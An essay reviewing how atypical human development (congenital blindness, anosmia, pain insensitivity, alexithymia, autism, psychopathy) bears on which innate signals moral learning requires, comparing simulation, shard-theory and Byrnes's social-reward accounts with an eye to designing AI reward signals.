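# Which innate signals does moral learning need? Evidence from atypical human development

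## How can a missing sense or feeling show what moral learning needs?

Moral learning is how a child comes to tell right from wrong and to care what happens to other people. Much of what the child learns comes from the surrounding culture and varies between cultures. But some events must feel good or bad before anyone has taught the child anything, because otherwise the child would be indifferent to praise, scolding and a playmate's tears. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether these innate responses are only ordinary pleasures and pains, which take on a social role as the child lives among other people, or also include special responses to other people's feelings.

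Human development offers a partial test of which senses and feelings moral learning needs. Some people are born without sight, smell or the ability to feel pain. Others have trouble identifying their own emotions, relate to other people in atypical ways, or respond little to another's distress. If someone grows up without a given sense or feeling and still comes to care about others, moral learning can happen without it.

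The answer interests AI researchers as well as psychologists. An essay in Asterisk describes the view of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that "steers" the learning by issuing rewards and other training signals. Byrnes expects future AI to share this design. Its builders would then have to choose rewards that lead it to care for others instead of being selfish. Anyone who wants the shortest workable list of signals needs to know which ones people don't need for moral learning.

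### Signals, values and facts

A toddler touches a hot pan, snatches her hand away and howls. Her pain is an innate signal, meaning a response that genes build without learning and that can shape later learning by rewarding, punishing or directing attention. The next day she shrinks from the pan before touching it. Her wariness is a learned value, since the pan itself now seems bad to her. Years later she learns that a pan stays hot for several minutes after the gas goes off. This is a learned fact, and it doesn't motivate her to do anything on its own, since people can use it either to prevent burns or to cause them.

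The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, takes "innate" to mean simply "unlearned". Without being taught, people like sweet tastes and slow stroking of the skin, and dislike bitter tastes and pain. Things that predict these sensations can come to be liked or disliked too. Children who eat broccoli dipped in sugar or peanut butter come to enjoy plain broccoli, and rats that have received shocks along with a light still fear the light after the shocks stop. Innate responses can also change, since people learn to like bitter tastes and chili.

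Carruthers also proposes a faster route, from belief to feeling. People enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive, and he suggests that children take in social norms in a similar way, by hearing that an action is bad, believing it, and then coming to feel it as bad. If he is right, a person who lacks some innate signal might still learn the matching value from what other people tell them.

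In machine learning, a reward signal is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. In a brain, it is the internal event that sugar usually causes, rather than the sugar itself.

The same division applies to moral life. Babies cry when they hear other babies in distress. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* (2025) treats this reaction as a primitive contagion, which can occur without any sense of whose distress it is, and it is plausibly an innate signal. A six-year-old's dislike of seeing her friend left out of a game is more likely a learned value, and her knowledge that the friend cannot eat nuts is a learned fact.

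### Judging, minding and acting

A man finds a wallet full of cash. If he knows that keeping it would be wrong, he has made a moral judgment. If the wrongness bothers him, he has moral concern. If he hands the wallet in, that is moral conduct. One can easily occur without another. He may know that keeping the money is wrong and not mind, mind a lot but keep it because the rent is due, or hand it in only because there is a camera over the door. One study of psychopathy is titled *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, but experiments on how psychopathy affects decisions in moral dilemmas have given conflicting results.

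"Empathy" needs similar care, because researchers use the word for different things. *Empathy at the Gates* attributes much of the disagreement over whether empathy is useful to this ambiguity. Suppose a small boy is terrified of a harmless dog, and his screams make a nearby baby cry. The baby is having a vicarious response, a feeling or bodily reaction that another's feeling sets off. An older bully sees exactly how frightened the boy is and finds it funny. Recognising the boy's fear is part of mentalising, which means working out what another person believes, wants or intends (psychologists also call this theory of mind). The boy's father feels no fear, but he kneels down to comfort him. He has empathic concern, which means caring about the other's welfare. *Empathy During Crises* points out that this kind of concern promotes helping and need not involve sharing the emotion. A condition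 that weakens one of these abilities may leave the others intact, so a low score on a test of recognising faces, for example, is poor evidence about whether someone cares.

The standard test of moral judgment is the moral/conventional task, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators developed from the 1970s on. This account follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. The experimenter describes a small misdeed, such as one child pushing another off a swing at school, and asks whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it or if it happened at a school in another country, and why it is wrong. The experimenter then asks the same questions about a child who comes to school in pajamas. People who think the push is wrong everywhere, whatever the principal says, are treating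 it as a moral matter, and they will typically explain their answer by pointing to the harm. If they think pajamas are wrong only where a rule forbids them, they are treating that rule as a convention.

Other items contrast hitting, stealing and wrecking someone's property with chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name. Most children distinguish the two kinds by age four, and often earlier. Turiel argues that a child perceives what hitting does to the victim and infers that it is wrong. If he is right, it should matter whether the child can see the victim's face or has ever been hurt. The task measures only judgment, and critics dispute whether its pattern of answers identifies moral judgments.

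### Six conditions and what each one alters

Congenital blindness, the absence of sight from birth, deprives a child of visual input such as the sight of other people's tears, smiles, flinches and gaze direction. It may also remove an innate signal. The essay in Asterisk describes the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the midbrain that picks out faces, motion and threats before the rest of the brain has learned what a face is. Blindness that originates in the eyes would also deprive this system of input.

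Congenital anosmia, the absence of the sense of smell from birth, affects an estimated one or two people in 10,000, according to *Human olfactory dysfunction*. It too is the loss of a channel, which carries warnings of fire and spoiled food and, as *Learning about the Functions of the Olfactory System* notes, also seems to help people detect emotion in others. Families tend not to notice the isolated form, which comes with no other known disease, until the child is about ten, and the diagnosis takes another 13 years on average. Most of these children therefore grow up with nobody making allowances for them, so special teaching cannot explain how they turned out.

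Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare inherited inability to feel physical pain from birth. It removes a punishment that people feel first-hand, probably the bluntest one to have evolved. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes several genetic forms with different side effects. People with the condition mostly keep their sense of touch and of where their limbs are.

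Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, usually along with a habit of attending to outward events. Under stress, people with more of the trait may notice general distress but be unable to say whether it is anger or fear. They may well have the emotion, but alexithymia alters their access to it. *Alexithymia in autism* estimates that about 10% of the general population have a high level of the trait. Luminet and Nielson (2024), in *Alexithymia*, stress that everyone has it to some degree and that it is "difficulty rather than inability".

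Autism is a group of conditions that involve some difficulty with social interaction and communication, and often unusual reactions to sensations or trouble switching between activities. WHO's *Autism* (2025) estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide were autistic in 2021, with widely varying abilities and needs. Two proposals about how autistic people differ bear on moral learning. One is that they find social contact less rewarding. The psychologists Jaswal and Akhtar, whose objections appear in *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research*, reply that autistic people say they want relationships, and that an unusual social manner can have causes other than low interest. The other proposal is that autistic people have a deficit in mentalising, the ability to infer what others think and feel. Critics say the evidence for this has replicated poorly, and *A cross-cultural examination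 of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (2025) examines the alternative that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other.

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. It is relevant here because people with it seem to respond weakly to other people's distress. Raters usually measure it with a 20-item checklist. They score each item from 0 to 2 after interviewing the person and searching their files, and the common cut-off is 30 out of 40. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled earlier surveys and estimated the prevalence among adults at 1.2% by this checklist and 4.5% across all instruments, so the figure depends heavily on the definition. The paper also reports growing support for treating psychopathy as a matter of degree, and many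 people with high levels of it are not offenders. In children, researchers instead assess callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low empathic concern and shallow emotion), which indicate a higher risk of psychopathy later.

### What an absence can prove

If a signal is missing from birth and concern for others develops anyway, that signal is not necessary for concern. The signal must be missing from birth because a person who loses her sight at thirty has already watched faces for thirty years, and learned values outlast the signals that created them, as with the rats and the light. A gene can likewise be essential for building a system but much less important for running it. Mckenzie and colleagues review experiments in which researchers deleted the gene *Prdm12* in mice. Mice that lost the gene as embryos grew up with an impaired sense of pain, but deleting it in mature pain-sensing neurons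 left most pain responses intact.

When someone who lacks a signal does not develop concern for others, the inference is far weaker, because the signal may have been necessary or something else may have failed along with it. The case report *A Boy Who Knows No Pain* mentions that the form of pain insensitivity that also prevents sweating can bring developmental delay. It can also mean many medical procedures. Mckenzie and colleagues cite a series of 35 patients who had 358 procedures under anaesthesia between them. If a child with this condition turned out indifferent to others, we could not tell whether the cause was the missing pain, the delay or the medical treatment. Alexithymia presents a similar problem, because childhood neglect and trauma are among its possible causes and could damage concern for others by a separate route. It can also begin in adulthood and is never total, so it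 cannot reliably show how people develop when a feeling is entirely missing from birth.

How researchers select participants also matters. People with blindness, anosmia or pain insensitivity enter a study because they lack a sense, which leaves open how much they care about others. For psychopathy, however, weak concern for others is part of what qualifies a person, since the checklist includes "lack of remorse and guilt" and "lack of empathy" (*Rational, emotional, or both?*). If a study then finds that people with psychopathy have a muted response to distress, that response is a candidate cause of their callousness, but the finding doesn't show that everyone with the response becomes callous. Testing that would require identifying children who have the muted response and following them as they grow up.

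Even a clear finding that a signal is not necessary does not show that it is unused, because another signal may be able to take its place. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a child can come to care about others by either seeing or hearing their distress, as long as noticing it feels bad to her. A study of blind children would find that sight is not necessary, and a study of deaf children would find the same of hearing. Both findings would be correct, but they would not show that a child could do without both senses. A designer who removed both would build a learner that never notices anyone's distress. In this example, only the bad feeling is strictly necessary, but it is not sufficient without sight or hearing.

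Conditions that remove two signals at once are useful because neither signal can compensate for the loss of the other. *Ocular manifestations among patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* reports that some variants of the gene *SCN9A* abolish both pain and smell but leave the other senses and intellectual ability intact. If people with these variants turn out to care about others in the ordinary way, that could not be explained by one of these two senses compensating for the other.

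Carruthers describes deaf children who grow up among hearing people with no sign language to learn from. They invent their own gesture systems, which they use to tell stories and talk about absent things, and the adults around them often copy their gestures. These children lack the usual channel for language, but they still have the drive to communicate and find another channel. This might suggest that children can compensate for a missing channel more easily than a missing drive, but one example from language is weak evidence for a claim about morality.

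Other people can also make up for the missing signal. A child who feels no pain still lives among people who wince, warn and explain, and on Carruthers's account, believing them may be enough for her to start feeling as they do. Her case would show that one person can learn moral concern without the signal in a society where almost everybody else has it. It couldn't tell us whether concern for the injured would ever have arisen in a community without pain, and no such community exists to study.

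### Thirteen people

Several of these conditions are rare, so the studies are small. Imagine one that tests 13 people who have lacked some signal from birth, and finds ordinary concern in all 13. Let *p* be the true share of such people in whom concern fails to develop. The chance that a single participant shows no failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 13 show none is (1 − *p*)¹³. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

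(1 − *p*)¹³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

A perfect record in 13 people is thus compatible with failure in about one person in five. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) gives the formula and a shortcut from the statistician Hanley. For more than about 30 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 people with no failures. The calculation assumes independent observations, but in an inherited condition some participants may well be siblings from the same home, and 13 people would then provide less information than 13 strangers.

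The result also needs a baseline for comparison, because concern sometimes fails in people who have every signal. A rough baseline is the 1.2% of people who reach the checklist's cut-off for psychopathy. If lacking the signal raised that risk tenfold, to 12%, a group of 13 would still contain no affected person about 19% of the time (0.88¹³), so a study of that size could easily miss a very large effect.

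Even so, one well-documented person who never had the signal and who plainly cares about others is enough to refute the claim that it is strictly necessary. Evidence from 13 people cannot settle whether the signal makes concern for others more likely, or whether some children depend on it more than others do.

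## What do rival theories say must be built in?

Theorists disagree about what genes have to supply for moral learning, so they make different predictions about which of the six conditions damage concern for others. For example, if people grasp a friend's pain by drawing on their own, a child who never feels pain lacks something essential and might grow up indifferent to other people's injuries. But if the brain rewards people directly when a friend seems happy, or if people reason their way to a duty to help, she may lack very little.

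### Feeling another's pain through one's own

Near the start of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith describes a man on the rack. Smith argues that we cannot sense what the man feels, so we imagine ourselves in his place and feel a weaker version of what we would feel there. Smith called this "sympathy", but the usual word now is "empathy", as the psychologist Paul Bloom notes in *Against Empathy*.

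A workshop summary from the National Academies reports that in brain scans, two regions, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, are active both when people have an experience and when they watch someone else have it. Simulation theorists take this overlap as a sign that observers replay the other person's state in their own brains. But a region that responds to anything alarming would also be active in both cases. One speaker at the workshop also warned that feeling another person's emotion does not necessarily lead to helping.

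The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), explains how the replaying could arise without any special mechanism. A brain builds a detailed model of the world and separately learns, from pleasure and pain, to predict how good or bad each situation will be. "I stub my toe" and "you stub your toe" have most of their content in common, so the brain probably represents them in similar ways, and the prediction that one is bad carries over to the other. To prevent this, the brain would need separate concepts for what happens to oneself and what happens to others, which Millidge estimates would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.

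If Millidge is right, empathy needs no innate signals beyond ordinary pleasures and pains, although evolution may have since strengthened or restricted it. The theory predicts that people feel most empathy for those who resemble them, and that nearly all mammals show some. Millidge cites rats that give up food when pulling the lever for it would shock another rat. But people can't feel something on another's behalf unless they have already felt it, or something like it, themselves.

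### Why borrowed feelings should fade

Steven Byrnes accepts that feelings spill over in this way, but in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) he argues that the spillover is a mistake that learning soon corrects. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, which looks similar, until she tastes it. Likewise, a baby who loves hugs may be pleased to see somebody else get one. But she feels no warm touch when that happens, so her brain should learn to value the two events differently, just as adults easily tell their own dinner from a friend's.

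A simple learning rule makes the argument precise. Let *V* be the value that a child's brain gives to another child's distress, and let *r* be the reward that actually follows. After each episode,

*V* ← *V* + 0.1 × (*r* − *V*).

The 0.1 is the learning rate, the share of the error that the brain corrects each time. Suppose *V* starts at −1, as bad as the child's own distress, and nothing bad then happens to her, so *r* = 0. Each episode leaves *V* at 90% of its previous value. After 20 episodes *V* is −0.9²⁰, or about −0.12, and after 50 it is about −0.005.

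If the other child's distress also triggers an innate vicarious response worth −0.5 every time, *V* after *n* episodes is −0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. It is −0.56 after 20 episodes and settles near −0.5. The borrowed feeling disappears in both cases, and only the innate signal keeps *V* below zero in the long run. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a child, but the end point does not depend on the learning rate. Without the innate response, a rate of 0.01 would leave *V* at −0.82 after 20 episodes and still take it to zero eventually.

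"Eventually" could be a long time, though. Many adults still flinch when they see someone take a punch in the stomach. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes points out that a brain should learn very little from false alarms of this kind. If a flash in the corner of the eye precedes a blow only 2% of the time, tensing up every time is still worthwhile, because 50 needless flinches do less harm than one unprotected blow. Byrnes doubts that this would keep empathy in general from being unlearned, because the brain devotes far more neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad than to deciding when to flinch, so it can make much finer distinctions between thoughts.

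Some readers of the essay objected that the feeling is not a stored value. Other people are hard to predict, and the most efficient way to predict them may be to use one's own brain as a model of theirs, which would produce the feeling afresh each time. Byrnes agrees that people do this but denies that doing so brings a motive to help. For example, one reader who won a strategy game with a last-minute comeback described picturing the opponent's dismay and enjoying it.

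The best reply, in my judgment-free terms of arithmetic, is that *r* may not be zero.

For an older child, a baby brother's crying may mean tired parents and a cancelled outing. If his distress brings the child something as bad as −1 on half of all occasions, *V* will stay around −0.5, just as it would with an innate vicarious signal. One reader similarly argued that being nice to people benefits us in almost every setting, so the brain never unlearns it. Byrnes answers that people readily drop childhood habits when the incentives change. Children learn that they must not drive, but feel no unease about driving once they are old enough. Teenagers are also notorious for not caring about their parents' happiness, even while they depend on them. Incentives explain considerate behavior well. They explain less well why anyone cares about strangers who can neither help nor hurt them, although many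 people care rather little about such strangers.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that learned empathy lasts. Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* reports a study at the University of Southern California in which people became more likely to empathise with someone whose happiness had brought them rewards, and the connection stayed strong after the rewards stopped. Carruthers's rats likewise went on fearing the light after the shocks ended. Both results count against very rapid fading. But the people in the study presumably had whatever innate social signals humans normally have, which could have kept the connection going.

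In an exchange with Byrnes, Millidge concedes part of the argument. He agrees that people often do become desensitised. Where they don't, he suggests, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or punishment. This is close to Byrnes's theory, so the two disagree mainly about how much evolution had to add.

### Simple rewards and a lot of learning

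It is not obvious that genes could build a signal that renews concern. According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, genes supply only crude rewards and a general ability to learn, and values develop from these through experience. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts form a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby. In this theory, a person's values are the collection of such shards.

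In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues for keeping the innate part simple. Suppose an engineer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn the concept of a tree during training, but the engineer cannot predict which parts of the network will encode it, and so cannot write code in advance that rewards the AI for thinking of trees. The same problem applies to genes, because the brain learns its concepts after birth. Genes can connect a reward to signals from the retina, whose location is predictable, so they could build a crude detector for cute faces. But Turner thinks they cannot build a circuit that detects the thought "my friend is in trouble".

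Genes could specify where in the brain to find a concept if people's concepts tend to end up in roughly the same places. Turner argues against this using congenital blindness. Brain areas take on very different functions in people who have never seen, so their concept of a person probably lies somewhere else. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss it, and blind people would lack whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. Turner assumes that they do care about others, and concludes that the circuit either doesn't exist or doesn't matter much. Turner acknowledges that this argument rules out only a fixed location. Genes might instead encode a few rough templates that, once the brain has learned about the world, are matched to the neurons that respond to them most strongly. Turner nevertheless put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought at about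 8%, and later at 3%.

A reviewer of Turner's essay objected that circuits for fear, hunger and pain evolved long before the cortex, which learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. Just thinking of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this mechanism but asked for evidence that it gives genes any reliable access to abstract ideas.

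Critics from behaviour genetics also object that genetic differences account for part of the variation in people's values, and that their share tends to grow between childhood and adulthood. The critics would expect it to shrink if genes merely set up some rewards at birth and left the rest to experience. Pope replies that shard theory concerns how genes influence values, and he roughly guesses that they explain about half the variation in a typical trait. Mathematical ability is heritable too, but Turner doubts that genes encode any mathematics, since they might simply improve learning in the relevant brain regions. Byrnes adds that if people inherit slightly different reward systems, each will need time to find the way of life that suits theirs, so genetic influence should grow with age. Shard theory can therefore accommodate heritability, which makes heritability of little use for testing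 it.

*Shard Theory*, a critique from psychology, also argues that the theory fits simple conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning. The effect of a wine's price on its taste, which Carruthers discusses, looks like one such influence.

Pope and Turner's friendship example also leaves open why the smile is rewarding. Genes may have made it so, or the smile may have become rewarding because smiling people previously provided food and warmth. In the second case, the friendship-shard faces the fading problem once smiles are no longer followed by food or warmth.

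### A reward for other people's feelings

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes hypothesizes that genes indirectly reward people for how others feel, through a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Nobody has yet found the whole circuit.

It starts with crude innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, ways of walking, voices, touch and smell. Any of them can switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person". The brain also learns to predict this signal, so that later just thinking of somebody can switch it on.

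For a fraction of a second, the signal makes the brain stop attending to its own body, so the part of the cortex that models feelings can represent whatever feeling fits the person in view. Byrnes gives the example of an employee with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor in the employee's brain has learned from experience that conversations with Zoe are stressful for the employee. A second has learned only what the employee's own stress feels like, and it now responds if Zoe seems stressed. Older parts of the brain can use this brief response without a concept of Zoe because they already have signals for stress, pain and pleasure. The second predictor stops learning during the response, so it does not unlearn the response when nothing has happened to the employee.

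Next comes a setting that runs from friend to enemy. If Zoe counts as a friend, her apparent pleasure produces a positive reward and her displeasure a negative one. If she counts as an enemy, the signs flip, and her misfortune feels good. Finally, the employee's own momentary arousal scales the reward up or down. A boss and a neighbour may both be friends, but the boss's mood matters more because more is at stake. As a rough formula,

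reward = friend setting × arousal × apparent feeling.

With a friend setting of +1, arousal of 0.5 and an apparent feeling of −1, the reward is −0.5, the same as the standing signal in the calculation above. With an enemy setting of −1, the same suffering gives a reward of +0.5.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output by whether the other person is thinking about us. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure or displeasure of believing that someone we like feels good or bad. Approval Reward is the same response when that person's feeling is about us, and it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other (*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, 2025). Byrnes attributes much of people's wish to help, follow norms and win admiration to Approval Reward. Two other kinds of reward, which apply to enemies, produce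 spite and picking fights. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward can both arise from thought alone, so news of a friend's illness is upsetting even over the telephone.

Even a working Sympathy Reward does not guarantee kindness. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to witness, and people can get relief by helping, but also by looking away, deciding the friend is really fine, or coming to see the friend as an enemy. Byrnes thinks people look away less than they otherwise would partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

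Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, but calls the compassion circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". The revised *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) still offers only a sketch. The animal evidence is consistent with the circuit but not decisive. Rats will free a trapped rat, but only when they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes admits that they might just find the sound of a happy rat rewarding, which would require no readout of feelings. A reader of *Social drives 1* questioned the friend-or-enemy setting by citing a survey in Afghanistan, in which 63% of respondents said they would help a wounded enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. They might have been expressing a sense of duty, but their answer fits poorly with the view that an enemy's pain simply feels good.

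Other theories with a dedicated signal need less machinery. In James Blair's violence inhibition mechanism, for instance, signs of distress directly interrupt an attack.

### Reason and innate moral rules

In all of these theories, concern for others depends on feelings. Immanuel Kant thought instead that reason alone could both show people their duty and move them to do it. Jeanette Kennett's argument from autism belongs to the Kantian tradition.

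Bloom's case against empathy is more limited. He thinks shared feeling is a poor guide to doing good but favours compassion and kindness, so he still needs people to care about one another. In *Against Bloom*, Masterson (2020) defends Smith's fellow-feeling and disputes that we would, or even could, be better off without it. Jesse Prinz, in another essay called *Against Empathy*, argues that empathy is neither a necessary cause of moral judgment nor the motive behind it, and assigns those roles to other emotions, such as anger and disgust. On Prinz's view, a person might lack vicarious responses and still make moral judgments, but someone with no emotions could not.

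Other theorists compare morality to language. John Mikhail, for example, proposes an innate "moral grammar", a set of unconscious rules that distinguish, among other things, intended from accidental harm. Turner's argument is a problem for this view, because a rule about intended harm needs some way to pick out intentions, and a child may have to learn what an intention is. Even if that problem were solved, innate rules and reasoning could explain moral judgment without explaining moral concern.

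### What each theory predicts

Blindness and anosmia do little to distinguish the theories, because sight and smell are each only one of several ways to trigger the detectors Byrnes proposes. A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggested that, if Byrnes is right, somebody who saw no human face for months might become a psychopath. The theory doesn't predict this for blind people, since voices and touch also trigger the detectors.

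Insensitivity to pain is a better test. A strict simulation theorist should expect people with the condition to respond weakly to others' injuries, but not to others' grief or fear, because they have felt those emotions themselves. Byrnes's circuit could still detect that an injured friend is unhappy, because its readout of general displeasure can learn from any unpleasant experience. For alexithymia, the simulation theorist's prediction depends largely on whether simulation requires people to identify their own feelings or only to have them.

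Byrnes suggests that many autistic people respond readily to a person they glimpse or overhear but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. If so, they would have fairly typical sympathy but a weaker drive for approval. Byrnes proposes that people with psychopathy have unusually low arousal, which would weaken the social rewards but leave drives such as hunger intact. Millidge instead expects them to have a general problem in learning from rewards and punishments, with low empathy as one result. Testing how people with psychopathy learn from non-social punishments could help decide between the two accounts.

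Most entries in the table are inferences from the theories, not predictions that their authors have published.

| Condition | Simulation | Crude rewards plus learning | Byrnes's social reward | Reason or innate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital blindness | Concern develops through voices and words | Concern develops by other routes | Concern develops; voices and touch suffice | Ordinary judgment |
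| Congenital anosmia | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Ordinary judgment |
| Insensitivity to pain | Weak response to injury, ordinary response to grief | Weaker concern about injury unless others teach it | Concern largely intact | Ordinary judgment once the child knows what injury does |
| Alexithymia | Less accurate sharing of feelings | Little effect if rewards still work | Concern present, readout perhaps blurred | Ordinary judgment |
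| Autism | Depends on how well the person reads others | Slower social learning if contact is less rewarding | Sympathy fairly typical, approval often weaker | Ordinary judgment, especially with explicit rules |
| Psychopathy | Weak concern because the person's own feelings are weak | Poor learning from punishment of every kind | Weak social rewards, other drives ordinary | Judgment intact, lack of concern unexplained |

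## Can people born blind learn to understand and care about others?

Sighted babies learn a lot about people by seeing their smiles, frowns and tears, and they use a parent's expression to judge whether a stranger or a steep drop is safe. A baby who is blind from birth still hears the parent's tone of voice. But as Chen and Monroy (2026) point out in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, the baby gets far less information about what the parent feels. Parents also get less back from the baby. Many studies suggest that blind infants make fewer facial expressions and start fewer interactions, and some freeze and go quiet when someone touches or speaks to them. Parents tend to adapt by being more explicit about their feelings and intentions.

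Some theorists think looking at things together is the foundation of social understanding. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* describes two such views. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen gives a central role to a mechanism for sharing visual attention, which helps infants develop a theory of mind. Peter Hobson emphasises moments when a child and an adult attend to the same thing and each notices the other's interest. For example, a toddler looking at a wasp sees her father frown at it and learns that he dislikes it. If social understanding requires this shared looking, people born blind should have lasting trouble understanding others. Byrnes's theory predicts much less trouble, because voices and touch can trigger the same innate response as eye contact.

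Even a short loss of sight can affect a baby's interest in faces. Chen and Monroy describe a study of 14 premature babies whose eyes doctors covered for a week during light treatment for jaundice. Afterwards, the babies' preference for face-like patterns was weaker than before, and weaker than that of 15 untreated premature babies. If an inborn attraction to faces gets social learning started, children who have never seen anything get no benefit from it.

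### Thinking about other minds

Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, scanned the brains of 10 blind and 22 sighted adults as they listened to stories about people's beliefs or about physical records such as photographs. Photographs can be out of date, as beliefs can, but understanding them doesn't require the listener to think about a mind. In both groups, the belief stories produced more activity than the record stories in the same brain regions, including the temporoparietal junction, which lies above and behind the ear. In a second experiment, these regions responded more to beliefs than to bodily sensations such as hunger. According to MIT News' *Thinking of you*, the blind participants predicted the characters' feelings as well as the sighted ones did.

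This result weakens Turner's argument from blindness, which assumed that people who have never seen probably store their concept of a person in an unusual place. In these blind adults, the brain regions for thinking about minds were in the usual places. Genes might still be unable to target a particular concept within them, since each point in a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. It is also unclear whether genes or some shared experience, such as language, determines where these regions are.

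Blind and sighted people could also show equal brain activity while thinking in different ways. A blind woman who hears that her friend saw a boyfriend drive off with a stranger might understand "saw" only as most people understand "quark". To test this, *Thinking about seeing* (Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe, 2014) reanalysed the 2009 study's scans of 13 sighted people and nine people blind from birth. In some of the study's stories, the main character learned something by sight, such as from a friend's worried face, and in others by hearing, such as from the friend's worried voice.

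The researchers split each person's scans in half and compared the fine pattern of activity between the halves. If a region's activity reflects whether a character found something out by seeing or by hearing, two sets of seeing stories should produce more similar patterns than a set of seeing stories and a set of hearing stories. The right temporoparietal junction showed this effect in both sighted and blind people. On a transformed correlation scale, similarity was 1.10 within the same kind of story and 0.95 across kinds for sighted people, and 1.10 and 0.93 for blind people. The differences are small, and the figures for blind people come from only eight participants. The left temporoparietal junction showed the effect only in the sighted group.

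Still, the blind participants seem to represent seeing as a distinct way of finding things out, although they have never seen anything. Koster-Hale and colleagues suggest that children can build a theory of how minds work from what other people say and do. A blind child whose mother says "I see your toy on the top shelf!" can work out that seeing works from farther away than touch. Even young blind children know that people can see things from a distance but not in the dark. A simulation theorist might reply that blind people construct an idea of seeing from hearing and touch, but that would still mean people can understand an experience without having had it.

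Koster-Hale and colleagues also tested whether the patterns differed between characters who ended up happy and characters who ended up miserable. They found no such difference in any of the mentalising regions in either group. The blind participants clearly knew who was miserable, because their ratings of the characters' feelings matched those of sighted people, but the scans don't show whether the misery bothered them.

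Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo (2020), in *Social cognition in the blind brain*, combined 17 brain-scanning studies of 212 blind and 267 sighted people. They conclude that the "social brain" develops without sight, but their evidence is weaker than one would expect from this many participants. They found no region that was consistently active in both groups, which they attribute to the small number of studies. A region around the right temporoparietal junction emerged only when they pooled the two groups, and a pooled result can come mostly from one group. Most of the experiments also had little to do with beliefs or feelings. Participants listened to voices, footsteps or scissors cutting paper, or felt plastic casts of faces and hands.

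### A slower start

Adults born blind may have caught up after a difficult childhood. The usual test for children is the false-belief task. In one version, a child finds that a thermos contains sunflower seeds and must say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect. In a harder, second-order version, the child must say what one person thinks another person believes.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave both versions to Chinese children aged seven to ten. They excluded children who were blind because of premature birth or brain injury, and teachers screened the rest for autism. The "legally blind" children had some useful sight, while the "totally blind" children could at most detect light. Yang and colleagues also tested sighted six-year-olds, who are shown in the last row of the table.

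| Group | Children | Vocabulary score | First-order false belief (out of 4) | Second-order false belief (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted, 7–10 | 60 | 51.1 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Legally blind, 7–10 | 33 | 34.4 | 3.85 | 3.09 |
| Totally blind, 7–10 | 23 | 33.9 | 3.17 | 2.30 |
| Sighted, 6 | 18 | 32.3 | 4.00 | 2.61 |

The totally blind children did worst, but they also knew far fewer words than sighted children of their age. Yang and colleagues found that the gap disappeared among children with large vocabularies and was widest among those with small ones. The second result is shaky because hardly any sighted children aged seven to ten had small vocabularies. The sighted six-year-olds are a better comparison because they knew about as many words as the blind children. They did only slightly better than the totally blind group on the second-order task, but they had perfect scores on the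 first-order task and the totally blind children did not. Vocabulary may therefore account for much of the delay, but probably not all of it. Blindness may also slow word learning, since parents often name things that they and the child are both looking at.

The delay was temporary. All 61 blind children aged 11 to 14 got full marks on both tasks. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5% among similar children. Yang and colleagues then gave 166 visually impaired people aged seven to 19 a harder test, which required them to notice when someone had been unintentionally tactless. Older participants and those with larger vocabularies did better, but the amount of remaining sight made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for age and vocabulary.

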